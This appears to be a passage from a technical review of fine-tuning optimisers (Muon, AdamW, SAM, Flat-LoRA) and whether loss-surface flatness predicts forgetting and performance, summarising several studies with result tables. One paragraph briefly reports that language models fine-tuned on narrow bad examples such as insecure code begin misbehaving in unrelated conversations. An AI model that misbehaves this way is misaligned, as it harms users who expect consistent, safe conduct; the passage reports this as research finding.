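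Sparse activations can favour AdamW only if fine-tuning updates line up with them in the way the second assumption describes. Under the first assumption, forgetting depends on the inputs only through the average of xxᵀ, which can be the same for sparse and dense inputs. Suppose the inputs have four entries. In one network, each entry is ½ or −½ at random. In another, a single random entry is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. The sparsity measure is 1 for the first network and 0.5 for the second, but the average of xxᵀ is a quarter of the identity matrix in both, so the same change to the weights causes the same forgetting in both. Liu, Wang and Zhang cite earlier support for the alignment in the second assumption only for Muon's measure of size, and only during pretraining.

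A direct test would fine-tune one pretrained model twice, once with AdamW and once with Muon, to the same loss on the new task, and measure the directional sharpness of the pretraining loss along each path. Watts and colleagues measured this kind of sharpness for models pretrained with and without SAM, but they fine-tuned all of them with AdamW. Liu, Wang and Zhang did not measure it for AdamW or Muon.

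Adding a SAM-like step to Muon gives a less direct test. Geetika and colleagues compared several such versions, and the two that compute an extra gradient at every step reduced forgetting the most in GPT-2. This fits the curvature explanation, but those versions also took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long per epoch as ordinary Muon.

### Muon's weaker results on mathematics

If the two optimisers should match, we still have to choose which one to use throughout. In the GPT-2 experiments, Muon started with a clear lead after pretraining, with lower loss on web text (2.974 against 3.010) and on all three new datasets, including mathematics (3.200 against 3.510).

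Fine-tuning removed much of that lead. Liu, Wang and Zhang compared using Muon in both stages with using AdamW in both. Muon had a much better frontier on instructions and a slightly better one on programming, but a slightly worse one on mathematics. They suggest that models trained with Muon tend to memorise examples before learning the patterns in them, which would hurt most on tasks that need new reasoning skills and have little data.

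To test this, they took 40 million tokens of web text, cut them into blocks of 1,024 tokens, and shuffled the tokens within about half of the blocks. Shuffling removes the language patterns that help with learning ordinary text, so a model can learn those blocks only by memorising them. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on the mixture, then prompted them with 128 tokens from the training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 8 exactly.

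| Optimiser | Correct on ordinary text (%) | Correct on shuffled text (%) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8 | 12.2 | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8 | 7.0 | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3 | 1.3 | 2.310 |

Muon learned the shuffled text best and the ordinary text worst, and it began to memorise shuffled text much earlier than the other two. But the ordinary text also came from the training data, so the models could have continued it correctly from memory too. The experiment shows that Muon uses more of its capacity on shuffled text, which doesn't necessarily make it worse at learning patterns. The experiment also involved no fine-tuning.

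### Does LoRA remove the mismatch?

Qu and colleagues recommend LoRA for using Muon on models pretrained with Adam. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that full fine-tuning beats LoRA once they tried many learning rates. Both findings can hold, because Qu and colleagues address the switch from Adam to Muon, while Liu, Wang and Zhang compare full fine-tuning with LoRA after a learning-rate search.

In Qu and colleagues' comparison of Adam and Muon, the choice of optimiser mattered less with LoRA, because LoRA limits how far the model can move from its pretrained weights. In their 561-million-parameter models, LoRA shrank the gap between fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser and fine-tuning with the other one by 39% for the model pretrained with Muon and 78% for the model pretrained with Adam. On Llama 2-7B, it cut the gap in mathematics from 4.3 points to 0.1. Across all their language and image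 tasks, it reduced Adam's advantage by an average of 0.72 points.

Liu, Wang and Zhang compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using the pretraining optimiser for both, and the results of Qu and colleagues agree with theirs. With the matching optimiser, full fine-tuning gave lower perplexity than LoRA on both of the 561-million-weight models, and better results in mathematics and programming on Llama 2-7B. In mathematics, LoRA closed the gap between Adam and Muon by raising Muon's score by 2.2 points and lowering Adam's by 2.0. In programming, it lowered both scores.

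LoRA's rank also matters. On mathematics tasks, Muon did as well as Adam or better at low and moderate ranks, but it got worse at high ranks while Adam kept improving. At high ranks LoRA resembles full fine-tuning, so the harm from mismatched optimisers returns. The reasonable reading of both papers is that LoRA limits the damage well when the optimisers have to differ, for example because Muon needs less memory, but that full fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate is better when they can match.

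### Do the differences survive careful tuning?

Most of these results come from two or three combinations of optimisers. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) tested 49 in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, with varying degrees of mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained seven models, each with 1.2 billion weights, on 24 billion tokens. Each model used a different fixed probability, from 0 to 1, of taking a Muon update instead of an AdamW update at each step. They then fine-tuned every model with each of the seven probabilities on Tülu-3, a broad mixture of instructions. They did three fine-tuning runs for each combination and averaged the scores on six benchmarks.

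Some models score well because they had better pretraining, and some fine-tuning methods are better for every model. To find the effect of matching itself, Zhao and colleagues subtracted both of these from each score:

effect of the combination = score − average for that pretraining mixture − average for that fine-tuning mixture + overall average

If matching helped, this number would be clearly positive for matched pairs. It was −0.2 points when both stages used AdamW, +0.2 when both used Muon, and between −0.6 and +0.3 for the other matched pairs. These differences were similar in size to the variation between repeated runs. Using more Muon in fine-tuning raised the average score regardless of the pretraining optimiser.

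Using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in pretraining loss. But Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting only at a learning rate of 0.0004, and the models pretrained with Muon gave their best fine-tuning results at 0.0008. In a separate test, they continued training on the pretraining data. Matched pairs of optimisers also did better there at one fixed learning rate, but the advantage vanished when they tuned the rate for each pair. The reduction in forgetting is therefore weaker evidence for matching than a full frontier would be.

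The learning rates also disagree with those of Qu and colleagues. AdamW worked best at 0.0004 on the AdamW model and at 0.0008 on the Muon model, so the mismatch doubled its best rate, whereas Qu and colleagues saw a mismatch reduce it to about a third. A lower best learning rate is therefore not a reliable sign of a mismatch, let alone of a sharper loss.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can choose the fine-tuning optimiser largely independently. Their results after longer pretraining make this less clear. The table gives average benchmark scores:

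| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, the two matched pairs scored 0.2 points higher on average than the two mismatched ones. After 193 billion, the difference was 1.5 points, several times the variation between fine-tuning runs. Muon still improved the Muon model by 2.9 points but no longer improved the AdamW model. If models become sharper with longer pretraining, as Watts and colleagues found, the direction of the fine-tuning steps should matter more, so this result is compatible with the curvature explanation. But there was only one pretrained model of each kind at this length.

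Larger public models show no clear penalty for switching from AdamW to Muon. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, all pretrained with AdamW, and Muon had the higher average in five. The differences were small except for Llama 2-7B, where Muon averaged 41.2 and AdamW 38.2. Muon also beat AdamW on GSM8K with that model, by 52.3% to 50.4%, whereas Qu and colleagues found the reverse. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned only on mathematics data and Zhao and colleagues used a broad mixture, so the fine-tuning data probably affects how much switching matters, and even whether it helps or hurts. In at least one other study, Muon also retained more general ability than AdamW.

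Zhao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. AdamW and Muon again gave similar scores, and both caused little forgetting. Forgetting followed the change in the model's output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, more closely than it followed the distance the weights had moved. For a small weight change Δ, this divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for the inputs used, so it combines distance with a kind of curvature along the path, as the forgetting formula does. This indirectly supports the idea that direction matters as well as distance.

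A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can begin to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Work from 2026 found that the choice of fine-tuning optimiser changes how far this misbehaviour spreads. This does not show that flatness is responsible, because two optimisers can reach solutions with the same curvature that respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, as sign descent and Muon did in the problem of finding W with Wx = y.

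## Does the flatness of a fine-tuned model predict how well it performs?

Flatness does not reliably predict how well a fine-tuned model performs. Among fine-tuned models of the same kind, the flatter ones are usually no better at the new task, and in one large set of image models they did worse on unfamiliar pictures. The loss on held-out examples predicts performance much better. Flatter fine-tuned models may keep more of their general ability, but the clearest evidence for this comes from only eight checkpoints.

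### A different loss surface

A pretrained model's flatness is measured on the pretraining loss at the weights where fine-tuning starts, while a fine-tuned model's flatness is measured on the new task's loss at the weights where fine-tuning ends, so one can be flat when the other is sharp. Suppose a network has one weight w, the pretraining loss is 5w² and the new task's loss is 0.05(w − 1)². Pretraining ends at w = 0, where the pretraining loss has a curvature of 10. Fine-tuning ends at w = 1, where the new task's loss has a curvature of only 0.1. The fine-tuned model is therefore very flat, but its pretraining loss has risen from 0 to 5.

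The forgetting formula therefore gives no reason to expect a flat fine-tuned model to have kept its old abilities. The argument for flatness here is the older one, which treats the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. On that view, a flat minimum should help more as the test data become less like the training data.

### Fine-tuned CLIP and BERT models

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether flatness predicts performance in transformers, including fine-tuned ones, and found no evidence that it does. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest models do well even if some sharp models do too. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of all model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. A value of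 0.2 means that the sharper model was worse in 60% of pairs and better in 40%.

The image models came from earlier work that had fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with captions, on ImageNet. The set included the original model and 71 fine-tuned models, which differed in learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay, label smoothing and data augmentation. The table gives the correlation between test error and worst-case adaptive sharpness at one radius. A positive correlation means that flatter models tended to have lower test error.

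| Test images | Raw scores | Scores rescaled to remove confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renditions) | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | −0.51 | −0.47 |

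On ordinary ImageNet, sharpness was almost unrelated to error. On hard or unusual images, the sharper model was usually better, as in 79% of pairs for ImageNet-A with raw scores. The choice of radius or measure does not explain this. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried twelve versions of adaptive sharpness, and on the last four image sets, 44 of the 48 correlations between sharpness and error were negative.

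They think the learning rate explains the pattern. Models fine-tuned at higher rates were flatter, but they also moved further from CLIP's original features. CLIP had learned those features from a much larger set of images than ImageNet, and the features worked better on unusual images. So higher learning rates flattened the loss on the new task but also did more damage to those features.

The experiment on language models rules out that explanation, because only the random seed varied. Other researchers had fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The seed determined the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training data. Andriushchenko and colleagues took 50 of these models, which were almost equally accurate on MNLI but differed widely on HANS, a test designed to catch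 models that rely on superficial clues. On one part of HANS, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

Flatness did not predict better performance. On MNLI, the twelve correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.05, though the models differed little in accuracy. On that part of HANS, all twelve were negative, from −0.09 to −0.58.

### Is the measure wrong, or the idea?

A possible objection is that large transformers stop training well short of a minimum, so their worst-case sharpness partly measures the slope of the loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones generalised better. This did not hold across ResNets trained with different augmentation, and in the transformers the relationship was absent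 or reversed.

They also give a theoretical reason to doubt that any single measure will work. Consider a regression model that stores each coefficient as the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the perturbation, its average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and its worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest of them. Compare two sets of coefficients:

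| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

Average-case sharpness is lower for the sparse solution, and worst-case sharpness is lower for the spread-out one. Low average-case sharpness is therefore a good sign if only a few inputs matter in practice, while low worst-case sharpness is a good sign if they all matter a little. In 200 small models of this kind trained on a sparse problem, a well-chosen measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, but choosing it required knowing that the problem was sparse.

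Since 2023, da Silva and colleagues have shown that part of the failure on transformers comes from symmetries that adaptive sharpness ignores, and their corrected measure does better, but other results are still negative. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, which sometimes generalised better and were more robust. They argue that the sharpness of a good solution depends on the function it has to compute. In their small classification problems, a tighter boundary between the classes made the minimum sharper even when the model generalised perfectly.

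### 224 fine-tuning runs on business tasks

O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten ran the largest recent test on language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, on four customer datasets (security, leasing, support and docs). They also varied the learning rate and batch size, for a total of 224 runs. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples.

For every run they used held-out data to measure the loss, the Fisher trace, and the quality of 200 answers, graded by the customer's own evaluation. They computed the trace from 64 sampled tokens per run. For LoRA runs it covered only the adapter (the small trained addition), so it does not measure how flat the loss is in the full weights. The grades are not fully independent of training, because the training examples were model outputs revised until they passed the same evaluation.

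O'Neill and colleagues decided beforehand what would count against flatness. Among runs with equal loss, the trace would have to add nothing to the ranking by quality. They then computed rank correlations separately for each combination of model and fine-tuning method:

- Lower loss went with better answers in all four groups, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.88.
- The trace had a weaker correlation than the loss in every group. For full fine-tuning of Llama, it had the wrong sign, with sharper models doing better.

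The trace fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, as the theory of gradient noise predicts. This relationship was strong in full fine-tuning and weak with LoRA, but the flatter models didn't give better answers.

These correlations cover all the runs in a group, so they do not hold the loss fixed. O'Neill and colleagues also compared only pairs of runs whose losses were within 0.01 of each other. The flatter run had the better answers in 57 to 77% of pairs, depending on the group. The highest figure was 17 pairs out of 22, for full fine-tuning of Qwen, with a p-value of about 0.008. That p-value is probably too low, because the group had only 32 runs, so some must appear in more than one pair, and because this was the best result of four. At most, flatness has a weak effect on task quality here, too small to help anyone choose settings.

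Model size accounted for most of the correlation between flatness and answer quality in a preliminary test of nine Qwen and Llama models that had been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned. The trace per weight had a correlation of −0.90 with answer quality, compared with −0.35 for the loss, but larger models had both lower traces and better answers. After adjusting for size, the correlation with the trace was only about −0.15.

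Flatness may be more useful for comparing datasets than for comparing training settings. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a system that predicts the result of fine-tuning from a short trial run. One of its inputs is the average rise in the loss when random noise disturbs the weights. According to the paper, this input separates datasets on which the model generalises well from those it overfits. O'Neill and colleagues compared runs on the same dataset, so their comparison would not reveal a difference between datasets.

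### Muon, AdamW and general ability

O'Neill and colleagues found a clearer link between flatness and general ability when they changed the optimiser. They fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each dataset with Muon and with AdamW, tried a range of learning rates for each, and kept the model with the lowest validation loss. They measured general ability with IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

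| | Muon compared with AdamW |
|---|---|
| Best validation loss | equal or lower on all four datasets, by at most 0.012 |
| Fisher trace | lower on all four, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Quality on the trained task | level (average difference 0.015) |
| IFEval accuracy | higher on all four, by 0.09 on average |

Across the eight selected models, the trace had a rank correlation of −0.71 with IFEval accuracy, so flatter models tended to follow instructions better. The loss had a correlation of only −0.36.

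With only eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and the models are not independent, because they come in four pairs that share a dataset. The comparison also rests on a single selected model for each optimiser on each dataset. If the two optimisers preserved instruction-following equally well, Muon would still come out ahead on all four datasets by chance one time in sixteen.

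Flatness also may not be the cause. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and this version of Muon scales its updates to roughly the size of Adam's, so the weights probably moved less with Muon. That would reduce forgetting even if the curvature were the same. O'Neill and colleagues could check this by comparing how far each model moved from its starting weights.

Their experiment with longer training weakly fits the same pattern. They used AdamW to fine-tune models for one, two, four and eight epochs. Among models with the same loss, a higher trace went with lower IFEval accuracy (a correlation of −0.19), but also with better answers on the trained task (0.34). Longer training may produce both, since it specialises a model further and moves it further from its starting point. In full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support data, IFEval accuracy fell from 0.73 after two epochs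 to 0.34 after eight.

Annealing the learning rate helped in fine-tuning, whereas in pretraining less annealing seems to leave a model that forgets less later. O'Neill and colleagues trained one model for eight epochs at a constant rate and another with a falling rate. The losses were almost equal, but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with the falling one. During fine-tuning, a high learning rate keeps moving the model away from what it knew, which may outweigh any gain in flatness. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single comparison.

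### Why did Muon forget more in other studies?

Qu and colleagues found the reverse with Llama 2-7B, a model pretrained with AdamW. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Qwen3-8B (Muon forgot less) | Llama 2-7B (Muon forgot more) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 examples of a business task | 100,000 mathematics examples |
| Muon's chosen learning rate, relative to AdamW or Adam | about 3 times lower | 5 times higher |
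| Test of retained ability | instruction-following | common sense and general knowledge |
| Difference in retained ability | 9 points better with Muon | 1.4 points worse with Muon |

The learning rate is the most likely explanation. Versions of Muon scale their updates differently, so the two ratios in the table are not directly comparable. But Muon did move Llama's weights much further than Adam did, and Qu and colleagues concluded that the damage grows with the strength of the updates. O'Neill and colleagues found that Muon's validation loss rose quickly when the learning rate went above its best value, while AdamW's stayed fairly flat. Muon might therefore damage general ability only when its steps are large.

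The choice of test could matter too, because a model can lose its ability to follow instructions without losing its knowledge. Qwen3-8B had an IFEval accuracy of 0.78 before fine-tuning, so it had a lot of this ability to lose. Neither study compared how much ability models retained under each optimiser over a full range of learning rates, as Liu, Wang and Zhang did with GPT-2.

### A ResNet moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10

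Taleghani and colleagues make the strongest recent claim that flatness predicts success after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, sometimes freezing the pretrained layers. Final sharpness had a rank correlation of −0.68 with test accuracy, so flatter models tended to be more accurate.

The learning rate and the freezing of pretrained layers probably affected both sharpness and accuracy. Sharpness fell smoothly during training at a learning rate of 0.0001 but jumped early on at 0.01. Freezing the pretrained layers gave the highest sharpness. Taleghani and colleagues explain that a classifier with fixed features needs large weights to make up for features that do not suit the new task. But unsuitable features would also lower accuracy directly, whatever the sharpness. A comparison that mixes frozen and unfrozen networks could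 therefore show a strong correlation between flatness and accuracy even if flatness made no difference within either group.

The measure covers only the last layer and rises when the network is unsure of its answers. Unsure networks tend to be less accurate, so confidence, rather than the shape of the loss around the weights, may also explain part of the correlation.

Higher learning rates were associated with sharper solutions in this study and with flatter ones in the CLIP study. High rates may have damaged pretrained features in both, which would explain why flatness looked helpful in this study and harmful in the CLIP study. A correlation between flatness and accuracy across learning rates is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison at a fixed rate.

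Taleghani and colleagues also fine-tuned 84 versions of the ResNet with SGD or AdamW and various learning rates and batch sizes. Sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the gap between validation and training loss. AdamW produced the sharpest models and the largest gaps, especially at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01, which are very high for AdamW. The correlation was weaker for other architectures, at 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16.

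Data augmentation reversed the relationship, as it did in the 2021 study of vision transformers. Taleghani and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of augmentation, 20 times each. Within each kind, sharper networks had larger gaps. But networks trained without augmentation were the flattest (2.5 on their scale, compared with 4.3 to 5.0 for the others) and the least accurate (73.5%, compared with 81 to 82%).

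### SAM and noise during fine-tuning

Correlations between flatness and performance cannot separate the effect of flatness from the effects of the settings that produce it, so experiments that deliberately flatten the loss during fine-tuning are more informative. Most of them use LoRA, so they must choose whether to flatten the loss around the small matrices B and A that LoRA trains, or around the merged weights W + BA that the finished model uses. Li, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flat-LoRA* that the loss can change little when B and A are slightly perturbed, yet rise sharply when the merged weights are.

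They show why applying SAM to B and A does not fix this. If G is the gradient with respect to the full weights, SAM's uphill step on the small matrices changes the merged weights by approximately

c G AᵀA

where c is a scaling factor. This holds because B starts at zero and stays small. Every row of this change is a combination of the rows of A. With a rank of 8 and a matrix with 1,000 columns, SAM therefore tests only 8 of the 1,000 directions in which a row could move.

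Flat-LoRA instead adds random noise to the merged weights at every step and uses the gradient there to update B and A. Like the smoothing in zeroth-order optimisation, this penalises average curvature. Rows with larger weights get more noise, much as in adaptive sharpness. The method needs no second gradient and can regenerate the noise from a stored random seed, so it takes little extra time or memory. On Llama 2-7B, training took 7 hours 33 minutes instead of 7 hours 22 minutes.

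Li and colleagues compared the options by fine-tuning a small language model, T5-base, on two tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC):

| Method | CoLA accuracy (%) | MRPC accuracy (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 82.87 | 88.56 | 1× |
| LoRA with SAM on B and A | 83.31 | 88.98 | 2× |
| LoRA with SAM on the merged weights | 83.67 | 89.26 | 2× |
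| LoRA with noise on B and A | 83.19 | 88.81 | 1× |
| LoRA with noise on the merged weights (Flat-LoRA) | 83.61 | 89.59 | 1× |

Perturbing the merged weights beat perturbing B and A in all four comparisons, as one would expect if the flatness of the weights the model actually uses matters. But the differences are 0.3 to 0.8 points, and repeated runs varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points, so the table is weak evidence on its own.

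The gains were larger on Llama 2-7B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 57.5% with LoRA, 59.4% with full fine-tuning and 60.7% with Flat-LoRA. Flat-LoRA also raised accuracy on a programming benchmark by about 3 points. It helped more when the test data differed more from the training data, as the displacement argument predicts. For a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the gain was 1.4 points on slightly corrupted images and 3.6 points on badly corrupted ones. The CLIP comparison of 2023 gave the opposite result, but its models also differed in learning rate.

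These results show that adding noise helps and are consistent with flatness being the reason. But noise also limits overfitting in other ways, and among the T5-base tasks the gains were largest on the small datasets, where models overfit most. The main direct evidence that Flat-LoRA flattens the loss is a set of plots for an image model. To test the explanation, Li and colleagues would need to check whether the models that became flattest also improved most.

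Other groups report similar or smaller gains. In *EFlat-LoRA*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) transfer perturbations of the full weights to the small matrices. Their method beat LoRA by an average of 1.0 point and full fine-tuning by 0.5 on language-understanding tasks. They say the link between sharpness and generalisation has not been fully explored for LoRA. *LORENZA* (2025) combines a SAM-like step with low-rank gradients, and reports higher accuracy than LoRA on several fine-tuning benchmarks while using less memory.

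SAM may not need to perturb the whole model. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a few layers at each step and freezes the rest. The method picks layers at random, favouring those with large gradients, on the assumption that they lie in sharper regions. In large language models, it computed gradients for only 21% as many weights as ordinary SAM and performed at least comparably. It also cut training time by up to 25.8% across the paper's experiments. Because the comparison is with SAM on the whole model, it does not test whether flatness helps.

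Almost all of this work measures performance on the new task. Fewer studies examine how SAM affects retention during fine-tuning, though Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier one in which adding SAM to AdamW substantially reduced forgetting when a language model learned a series of tasks. In that setting, each task's loss becomes the old loss for the next task, so the flatness at the end of one round of fine-tuning is the flatness at the start of the next, and the forgetting formula applies again.
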